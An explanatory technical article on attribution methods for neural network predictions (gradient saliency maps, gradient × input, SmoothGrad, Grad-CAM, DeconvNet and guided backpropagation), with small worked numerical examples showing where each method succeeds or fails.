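# Attribution methods for neural network predictions: saliency maps, DeconvNet and the requirement that attributions sum to the output

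## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to parts of its input?

An attribution method takes one prediction of a trained neural network and gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to that prediction. These parts, called features, are usually pixels in an image and words in a text. One use of these numbers is to check the network, since a classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts in its data. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) cites medicine and self-driving cars as fields where people need a guarantee that a model relies on the correct features.

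Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they give different results. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) shows the results of nine popular ones for the same photograph of a bird, and the highlighted pixels vary considerably between methods. This is partly because the word "mattered" can mean several things, even for a model simple enough to work out by hand.

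### From pixels to class scores

Researchers developed many of the early methods on convolutional networks, a kind of network that classifies images. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of numbers. For many of its experiments, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a network whose input grid has 224 rows, 224 columns and three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer transforms this grid, and each later layer transforms the output of the one before.

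A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias. It repeats this at every position. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a three-by-three filter for detecting ridges, with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight surrounding places. Over a patch of even brightness, the products sum to 0. When the filter is centred on a single pixel of brightness 1 against a black background, they sum to 8. An engineer chose the weights in this example, but a convolutional network learns them in training.

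The network then applies the ReLU, max(0, z), to the convolution's output, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without a step like this between them, two consecutive convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger one. Many networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block. For example, if a block held 3.2, −1.5, 0.2 and 0.7 before the ReLU, max-pooling keeps 3.2. This shrinks the grid and makes the result less sensitive to a pattern's exact position.

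The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters of seven by seven pixels. After ReLU, pooling and a step that evens out contrast, it yields 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Four more similar layers reduce the image to 9,216 numbers. The last layers are fully connected, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. They end in one number for each class the network can recognise, called the class score or logit.

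A function called the softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 0.67. Now let the second score drop from 1 to −1. The first class rises to about 0.84, although its own score has not moved.

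This is why most work on attribution explains the score rather than the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that would strongly excite one class. They maximised the score because a search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. When they also tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) follow the same convention in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

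### The gradient and backpropagation

Many attribution methods start from the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes and the others stay fixed.

Backpropagation computes the whole list at once. It rests on the chain rule of calculus: when one function feeds into another, the slope of the combination is the product of the two slopes. Take a network with two inputs and one ReLU,

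y = 3 · ReLU(2·x1 − x2),

at the input (1, 1). On the forward pass the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, the ReLU leaves it at 1, and the output is 3. The backward pass starts at the output with the value 1 and multiplies by the slope of each step on the way down. The factor 3 makes it 3. The ReLU received a positive number, so its slope is 1 and the value stays at 3. The two weights then give 3 · 2 = 6 for x1 and 3 · (−1) = −3 for x2. The gradient is (6, −3), and indeed raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06.

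At the input (1, 3), the weighted sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero. Its slope is also zero, which makes the gradient (0, 0). When the weighted sum is exactly zero, the ReLU has no single slope, and most software uses 0. Max-pooling also blocks some gradients, because its slope is 1 for the position that held the largest value and 0 for the others.

The chain rule allows the multiplication to be done in either direction. When the output is a single number, working from output to input takes much less computation because, as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* explains, each step multiplies a vector by a matrix rather than a matrix by a matrix. However, the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass in memory. Training uses the same procedure to find how the weights should change to reduce the network's errors. For an attribution, the weights stay fixed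 and the calculation continues down to the pixels. One forward and one backward pass give all 150,528 slopes.

### One number per feature, for one prediction

Deng and colleagues define an attribution for a trained network f and an input x = (x1, …, xn) as a vector a = (a1, …, an) in which a_i reflects the influence of x_i on the output f(x). For a classifier, f is the score of one chosen class, so the same photograph has one attribution for "dog" and another for "tennis ball". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way of drawing an attribution. The entries are arranged in the shape of the image, with red for positive entries, which mark features that push the chosen output up, and blue for negative entries, which mark features that push it down. Such a picture is called a saliency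 map, although many authors use that name only for the map made from the gradient.

This definition leaves "influence" undefined, but under it an attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes global explanations as those that cover the entire model. One of its examples is Network Dissection, which measures how well the units inside a network match concepts that people recognise. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation for one network. Their search for an image with a high "dog" score, for example, would produce a picture of the class as the network represents it, without using a particular photograph. Their saliency maps rank the pixels of a given photograph. Averaging local attributions over many inputs also gives a rough global picture of the model.

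An attribution is narrower than an explanation in the everyday sense. Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features, and they count rules, similar examples and altered inputs as other forms of explanation. They also warn against reading attributions causally. If a network that predicts illness gives a high number to a patient's postcode, the number describes the network's calculation and doesn't show whether moving house would change the patient's health.

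### Local sensitivity and contribution

Consider a score with no ReLU in it at all,

S = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2,

at the input x1 = 1, x2 = 10. The score is 7. Which feature mattered more?

| Feature | Value | Weight (local sensitivity) | Weight × value (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The weights are the gradient, and they measure local sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes as a feature changes. By that measure x1 matters four times as much as x2. The contributions measure how much of the score each feature supplies, which is 2 for x1 and 5 for x2. Both calculations are correct, but they rank the features in opposite orders. Simonyan and colleagues also begin with a linear score, and they measure a pixel's importance by the size of its weight. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats the contribution as the canonical attribution for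 a linear model, computed as the weight times the difference between the feature's actual value and its value in a baseline, a reference input for comparison. The contributions of 2 and 5 above use (0, 0) as the baseline.

Ancona and colleagues give the same flip a practical setting. An investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Someone with a spare dollar should put it into the second, which returns almost ten times as much. But of the final 115,000 dollars, the first investment supplied 105,000. It would be a mistake to use either figure for the other purpose. (Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution "local" and the second "global", which has nothing to do with the difference between one prediction and the whole model.)

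*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for use in geoscience, notes that local sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. Suppose x2 is a length of 10 metres. If it is recorded in centimetres instead, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.005, but its contribution remains 5. A ranking by gradient therefore depends on the units of the data. This is harmless for pixels on a common scale but matters much more for a table that mixes ages with incomes.

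The same work gives a nonlinear example, sin(x1) + cos(x2) at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, yet the sine term contributes 0 and the cosine term contributes 1. The example is persuasive partly because each feature has its own term, which makes its contribution easy to identify. Most networks mix their features, so someone has to decide how to divide their joint effect. Even in this example, the contributions depend on an unstated comparison. Relative to the output at (0, 0), the input being explained, neither feature contributes anything.

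Local sensitivities and contributions can be almost unrelated even in a well-trained network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared the two in a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The network predicted almost perfectly. At 500 points they computed local sensitivities, along with contributions from several methods that weight the network's response by the value of the input. The correlation between the two groups lay between −0.08 and 0.02, and rose to 0.35 at most when they ignored plus and minus signs. They also calculated counterparts of both quantities directly from the equations, and each counterpart fell into the group it was meant to match, so poor training is unlikely to explain the gap. The system has only three inputs, so these figures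 will not carry over to images.

### Three questions

People who ask for an attribution may want to know any of three things, and the linear score can illustrate all three. Suppose a system answers "yes" whenever S is above 6. At the input (1, 10), the score is 7, so the system answers "yes".

- **What would a small nudge do?** Adding 0.1 to x1 raises the score by 0.2, and adding 0.1 to x2 raises it by 0.05. The gradient holds the full answer.
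- **What change would alter the prediction?** The score has to fall by 1. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.5 is enough, and so is lowering x2 from 10 to 8. An altered input of this kind, close to the original but with a different prediction, is a counterfactual.
- **How is the output shared out among the features?** Of the 7 points, x1 supplies 2 and x2 supplies 5. Many methods require such shares to add up to the output, measured from the baseline, a condition known as completeness.

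Montavon and colleagues use a network that detects cars to illustrate the difference between measuring how the score responds to small changes in the input and dividing the score among parts of the input. The gradient addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while dividing the score addresses the more basic question, "what makes this image a car?" *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the same distinction, between explaining a local variation of the function and explaining why the function reached its value instead of zero.

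For a linear score, the first two questions can both be answered from the weights, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a network with ReLUs, the slope can change a short distance from the input, so a feature that has no effect when changed slightly may have a large effect when changed more. Each of the three questions then needs its own calculation.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to bring the difficulty out:

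y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

The example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to illustrate saturation, where increasing the input further doesn't change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a single-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | After the ReLU | y |
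|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For non-negative inputs, y = min(1, x1 + x2), so y equals the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. The inputs are like two pieces of evidence that are each sufficient alone, such as two clear views of the same animal in one photograph.

Each method below attributes the same prediction, the output of 1 at the input (1, 1), so the results can be compared directly. Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0), where the output is 0.

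## How does a gradient become a saliency map, and what does it measure?

The gradient of a class score is already an attribution, and turning it into a picture takes only a few more steps. The idea is older than deep image classifiers. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used gradients to explain single predictions of any classifier. With two classes, their explanation of an input x0 is

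η(x0) = ∇p(x) at x = x0,

where p(x) is the probability of the positive class.

One of their tests used measurements of 150 iris flowers and a classifier that separates the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have hidden this. The classifier gave only labels, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth probability model to imitate it and took that model's gradient.

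### Why the score and not the probability

Baehrens and colleagues point out that their explanation becomes zero wherever the probability is flat. In a network that ends in a softmax, this happens whenever the network is very confident. The slope of the probability of class c with respect to input x_i is

∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i).

With two classes this simplifies to P_1 · P_2 times the difference between the two slopes. If the scores are 10 and 0, P_1 · P_2 is about 0.000045, so the gradient of the probability is close to zero even when the scores respond strongly to the input. The formula also contains the slopes of the other classes, so a map for "dog" can mark a pixel that affects only the score for "cat".

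Simonyan and colleagues avoid both problems by using the class score for their maps, as they did when generating images of a class. But Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that an input which raises every class score equally has a non-zero gradient for each score, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. They correct for this by subtracting the average over all classes from the weights of the last layer.

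### From the gradient to the map

A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a particular image I0 a linear function approximates it. Simonyan and colleagues build the saliency map from the weights of this approximation:

1. Write S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b for images I near I0, where w is the gradient of S_c at I0 and b is a constant.
2. Compute w with one backward pass.
3. Take the absolute value of every entry.
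4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the values for its colour channels: M_ij = max over colours of |w_ij,colour|.

If a pixel's slopes are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, the map shows 0.05, without the sign or the colour. For their published pictures, Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and reflected versions of each image.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient is a display choice and does not suit every data set. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that it gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A plausible reason is that the same object can have slopes of either sign, since a dark ball on a bright background has negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. For handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative. Smilkov and colleagues also recommend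 capping the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a bright pixel as one where a small change would affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this interpretation, and it also describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at". That description is a stronger claim, because the score can be most sensitive to a pixel that isn't evidence for the prediction.

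### A test on finding objects

To check whether the maps point to objects, Simonyan and colleagues used them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a system must name the main object in an image and draw a box around it. Their network was trained on image labels alone, with no boxes. They treated the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. A colour segmentation algorithm then extended the two regions across the image, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object region.

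With five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the challenge winner, which did train on boxes. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before had also trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data set.

So the gradient carries information about where the object is, but it is harder to say how much. Part of the result comes from the segmentation step, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Some of the improvement over the 2012 entry may also come from better recognition, since that entry used an older kind of classifier. A box around the dog also does not establish that the network recognised the dog by the pixels that the map marks.

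### Saturation

In the running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the gradient can be zero even when both features contribute to the output. At (0.3, 0.2), the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 1), so both features appear in the saliency map. Raising the inputs to (1, 1) increases the output to 1, but the ReLU's slope is now 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the map is blank.

The gradient still correctly measures local sensitivity, since no small change to the input at (1, 1) changes the output. But it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

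### Noise cancelling

The opposite error, a strong mark on a feature that carries no evidence, can occur even in a linear model. Let

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise, f = x1 − x2.

Subtracting x2 from x1 removes the noise, so f equals the signal. If the signal is 0.5 and the noise is 3, then x1 = 3.5, x2 = 3 and f = 0.5. The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so a saliency map would show the two inputs as equally bright, even though x2 contains only noise.

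Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* to show that the direction of the weights depends largely on the noise. Their work builds on an analysis of linear models by Haufe and colleagues (2014). If x2 contains the noise at double strength, the best weights become (1, −0.5), so the mark on x2 halves, although the signal enters the data as before. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the gradient shows the filter that extracts the signal, not the signal itself.

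Marking x2 is an error if the map is meant to show where in the data the signal lies. But the model does use x2, since raising it by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, so a map meant to show what the function depends on should mark it.

Brain researchers often have the second aim, and some correct for the problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns that a model that decodes brain recordings may put weight on sources with no relevant signal because this cancels correlated noise. The correction, known as the Haufe transformation, replaces each weight with a quantity based on how the feature and the output vary together. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses their covariance. In the example above, if signal and noise are independent, the covariance of x2 with f is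 zero, and that of x1 is the variance of the signal.

It is less clear how far the problem extends to deep networks. Kindermans and colleagues examined the neurons of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and found that directions learned from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the weights did. This supports their account, though they had fitted the learned directions to the same criterion they used for the comparison. A separate test, in which they degraded images, also supported it. They also describe a case where the weights do align with the signal. When the noise has no structure that a subtraction could cancel, the smallest weights that extract the signal point in its direction.

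### Why raw maps look grainy

Raw saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the slopes fluctuate with very small changes in the input. They followed one pixel's slopes while moving from an image to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes changed considerably. ReLUs can cause such changes. In the running example, the gradient drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0) as x1 + x2 passes 1, and a large network has many such thresholds.

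Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the role of the ReLU by replacing it with a rounded version,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They trained otherwise identical networks with different values of β and measured how much fine-grained variation the gradient maps contained. On all four image sets, sharper units gave grainier maps. For one network, switching from the ReLU to β = 0.9 cut their measure from 0.390 to 0.202.

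This is good evidence that much of the grain comes from the function the network computes rather than from a fault in the calculation. Smilkov and colleagues call the fluctuations essentially meaningless, which can also be true, because a slope that is exact at one point may still be a poor predictor of the effect of any change large enough to see.

### Gradient × input

Three well-known modifications try to make the gradient more useful. The simplest multiplies each slope by the value of its input:

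a_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i.

Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) describe the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear score without a constant term, this product gives exactly the contributions from the previous section, 2 and 5. It measures contribution relative to an implicit baseline of zero, whereas the gradient alone measures local sensitivity.

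Gradient × input still fails under saturation. In the running example, both inputs at (1, 1) are multiplied by a gradient of 0, so the attribution is (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the method on a network that had to detect whether two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, both occurred in artificial DNA sequences. In the sequence they plotted, gradient × input missed GATA. Their later paper, the source of the running example, describes another problem, which occurs at thresholds. For the unit ReLU(x − 10), the attribution jumps from 0 just below x = 10 to about 10 just above it, although the output barely changes.

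Multiplying by the input also makes the map depend on which value the data encode as zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background are always zero in the map, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. The map may look sharper than the raw gradient, but some of that sharpness can come from edges in the photograph. Multiplying doesn't remove the noise-cancelling problem either. With the numbers above, x1 gets 3.5 and x2 gets −3, which add up to the correct output of 0.5, but almost all of each is noise.

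### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' own method keeps the gradient but averages it over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j M_c(x + ε_j), with each ε_j drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here M_c is the ordinary gradient map and σ sets the strength of the noise. They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map would be, and found them consistently more coherent than raw gradients on 200 randomly chosen images.

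The method no longer gives the exact gradient of the network. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is instead the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. If the absolute value is taken before averaging, the result is not the gradient of the blurred model either. A pixel with slope 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half gets 0 from the signed average and 1 from the absolute one.

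Noise can move the input out of a saturated region, but the usual amount is too small for the running example. At (1, 1), a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if its two inputs add up to less than 1. With σ = 0.2 this happens in about one in 5,000 copies, so averaging 50 samples will almost always give (0, 0). With σ = 0.5 it happens in about 8% of copies, but many of those are far from the input being explained. Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, such as brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of additional noise in almost every SmoothGrad map.

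The method is still used, and not only for classifiers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it with 20 samples to agents that learn by trial and error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 samples to clean up maps showing which pixels in a training image influenced a later prediction.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level grain by stopping the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, whose grids still record position but respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. Let A^k be the k-th grid in that layer and Z the number of positions in it. The method first averages the gradient over each grid to obtain one weight per grid, then adds up the weighted grids:

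α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij).

Suppose there are two grids, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues include this ReLU to leave out regions that probably belong to other classes.

They repeated the localisation test with VGG-16, using the same classifier for both methods. With five guesses, the error was 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 51.46% for gradient maps. (The match with the 46.4% above is a coincidence, since the networks and test images differ.) The gradient maps used a colour segmentation step, while Grad-CAM needed only a brightness threshold, so Grad-CAM's advantage in finding objects seems real.

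This method loses detail. For VGG-16, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map can locate a cat without showing which features, such as stripes, led the network to choose "tiger cat". Averaging also discards information about position. If a grid's slopes are positive on the left of the image and negative on the right, they can cancel, and the grid disappears from the map. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

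Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to measure what is lost through smoothing by comparing the fine-grained variation in each method's maps with that in the raw gradient. On two networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the seven methods they compared: 0.130 on the first, against 0.017 for SmoothGrad. They interpret the gap as a loss of faithfulness, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the slope at the image itself. But the measure gives the raw gradient a perfect score by definition, so it cannot show which map best identifies the evidence for a prediction.

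### Changing the network instead of the map

Gradient maps remain common despite these problems. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) calls saliency maps a widely used form of explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) says gradient methods are widely used but their results are often noisy and unstable. Both papers look for a remedy in training. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it, tends to produce gradient maps with a few strong pixels and little speckle.

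Lunk and colleagues offer an explanation for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They analyse a training objective closely related to adversarial training, in the limit where the data and neurons increase and the alterations to the inputs shrink. They prove that, among classifiers that predict equally well, this objective selects one that keeps small a combination of the function's complexity and the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Penalising such a sum is a standard way to push most entries towards zero.

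Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect with the Gini index, which is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5% and made the maps less stable, in that they could change more while the network's outputs hardly changed. Blurring the grids inside the network during training recovered some of that stability, though very little on CIFAR-10. Participants in a 65-person study found the maps from the blurred networks more sufficient and trustworthy. But those maps explain a different network, so they cannot clarify a prediction the original network has already made.

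## How does a DeconvNet trace an activation back to the pixels?

Saliency maps usually start from a class score, at the end of the network. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what earlier layers respond to. The first layer is easy to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels, so each filter can be displayed as a small picture. A filter in the fourth layer applies to the outputs of the third, so a viewer can learn very little from its weights alone.

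Their solution was to pick a single number inside the network and trace it back to the image with a deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. Zeiler and others had proposed DeconvNets in 2011 for learning from unlabelled images, but here a DeconvNet reuses the trained weights without any further learning. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the method to one month before the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

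### The algorithm

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one grid of numbers, called a feature map, and each number in the grid is an activation. To trace one activation back to the pixels:

1. Run the image forward through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position in each block held the largest value.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
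3. Unpool: send each value back to the recorded position and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply the ReLU to the result, which removes negative values.
5. Filter: pass the result through the layer's own filters in reverse.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where there is no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

The DeconvNet's output has the same shape as the image, but it is blank outside the patch that can influence the chosen activation. The DeconvNet does not reverse the contrast normalization step in Zeiler and Fergus's network.

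### What a switch records

Max-pooling discards information, so nothing can reverse it exactly. Take the block of four numbers from the first section, after the ReLU:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3.2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Max-pooling passes on 3.2. The switch for this block records "top left". If a backward signal of 5 later arrives at the block, unpooling places it there:

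| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

If the maximum, 3.2, had been at the bottom right in another image, the layers above would have received the same number, but the switch would send the 5 to the bottom right. Switches therefore preserve the layout of each image. They do not recover the discarded values 0.2 and 0.7, which is why Zeiler and Fergus call unpooling an approximate inverse.

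### Filters in reverse

As an example of step 5, suppose a one-dimensional filter has weights (1, 2, −1) and lies over three pixels with values (3, 1, 2). On the forward pass, its output is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. On the way back, the DeconvNet multiplies each weight by that 3 and assigns the products to the three pixels, which gives (3, 6, −3). If neighbouring positions also carry a signal, each adds its own scaled copy of the filter, and the copies overlap.

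A program can get the same result by sliding the filter over the feature map with its weights reversed, here (−1, 2, 1). For a two-dimensional filter, this means flipping it vertically and horizontally. The backward step multiplies by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix, so the flipped filters are called transposed filters.

The DeconvNet applies the filter's transpose, which is not its inverse, so the reconstruction differs from the original pixels. The pixels were (3, 1, 2) and the reconstruction is (3, 6, −3), which is the filter multiplied by three. Tracing one activation back through a single convolutional layer always gives a scaled copy of the filter, whatever the image contained. Apart from the scale, only the switches add information about the image.

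This also weakens Zeiler and Fergus's argument for step 4, which is that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. The example shows that the backward signal does not recover the activations. Negative values in it are also useful because they mark units that lower the activation being traced.

### The nine strongest activations

To find out what a feature map responds to, Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for the nine that activated it most strongly. They traced each of the nine activations back to the pixels separately and displayed the resulting pictures next to the matching image patches. They did this for a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5.

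| Layer | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

One feature map in layer 5 shows why looking at the patches alone is not enough. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed the grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it, so the map apparently detected grass. In a separate test on a few images, a feature map's activity fell sharply when a grey square covered the region shown in its traced picture.

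The pictures also showed that the network's lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while its upper layers took 40 to 50.

However, the top nine images out of 50,000 show only what activates a feature map most strongly. The map may respond more weakly to other things that matter for many ordinary predictions.

### How the pictures changed the network

Zeiler and Fergus also applied the method to the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, and found two problems. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a grid samples fine detail too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that each filter moved 4 pixels at a time.

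They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures, and the error on the validation images fell:

| Network | Error with one guess | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Their copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| The changed network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Their text puts the improvement at 1.7 percentage points with five guesses, because it compares 16.5% with the 18.2% that Krizhevsky and colleagues had published. (It calls this a test result, but the table in the same paper lists both figures as validation errors.)

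This is a rare case of an attribution method leading to a measurably better network, though DeconvNet was only partly responsible. The first-layer problem was visible in the filters themselves, without any tracing. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the two first-layer changes may not account for the whole gain. However, adding more filters to layers 3 to 5, a further change that did not come from the pictures, lowered the five-guess error by only another 0.5 points.

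Zeiler later entered the 2013 challenge under the name Clarifai. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) cites his work with Fergus for that entry, and *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) names Clarifai as the winner, with an error of 11.7%.

### Almost the same as backpropagation

Simonyan and colleagues compared the DeconvNet with backpropagation layer by layer and found only one difference.

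- **Convolution.** The gradient passes through the flipped filter, exactly as in a DeconvNet.
- **Max-pooling.** The gradient goes only to the position of the largest value, which is where the switch sends it.
- **ReLU.** Backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit's input was negative on the forward pass. A DeconvNet ignores the forward pass here and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative.

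A DeconvNet also starts from the activation's value, while a gradient calculation starts from 1. This only makes the whole picture brighter or darker, because each later step's output scales in proportion to its input.

Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient maps generalise the DeconvNet because gradient maps can start from any layer, including the class scores. The DeconvNet rule can also start from any layer, and later researchers have often applied it to class scores. The two methods still differ at the ReLU, and this difference can completely change the resulting map.

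### Three rules for the ReLU

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two tests into a third method, guided backpropagation. Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and R the backward signal that arrives from above. The methods then pass on:

- gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0;
- DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0;
- guided backpropagation: R if both z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

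Four units are enough to show all the cases:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal R | −1 | 4 | 5 | −6 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active and lowered the output. The gradient keeps its negative signal, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. Unit 2 was inactive for this image, so a small change to its input would not change the output. The DeconvNet still passes back a signal of 4, as if the unit had contributed to the prediction. Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal for unit 3, which was active and raised the output.

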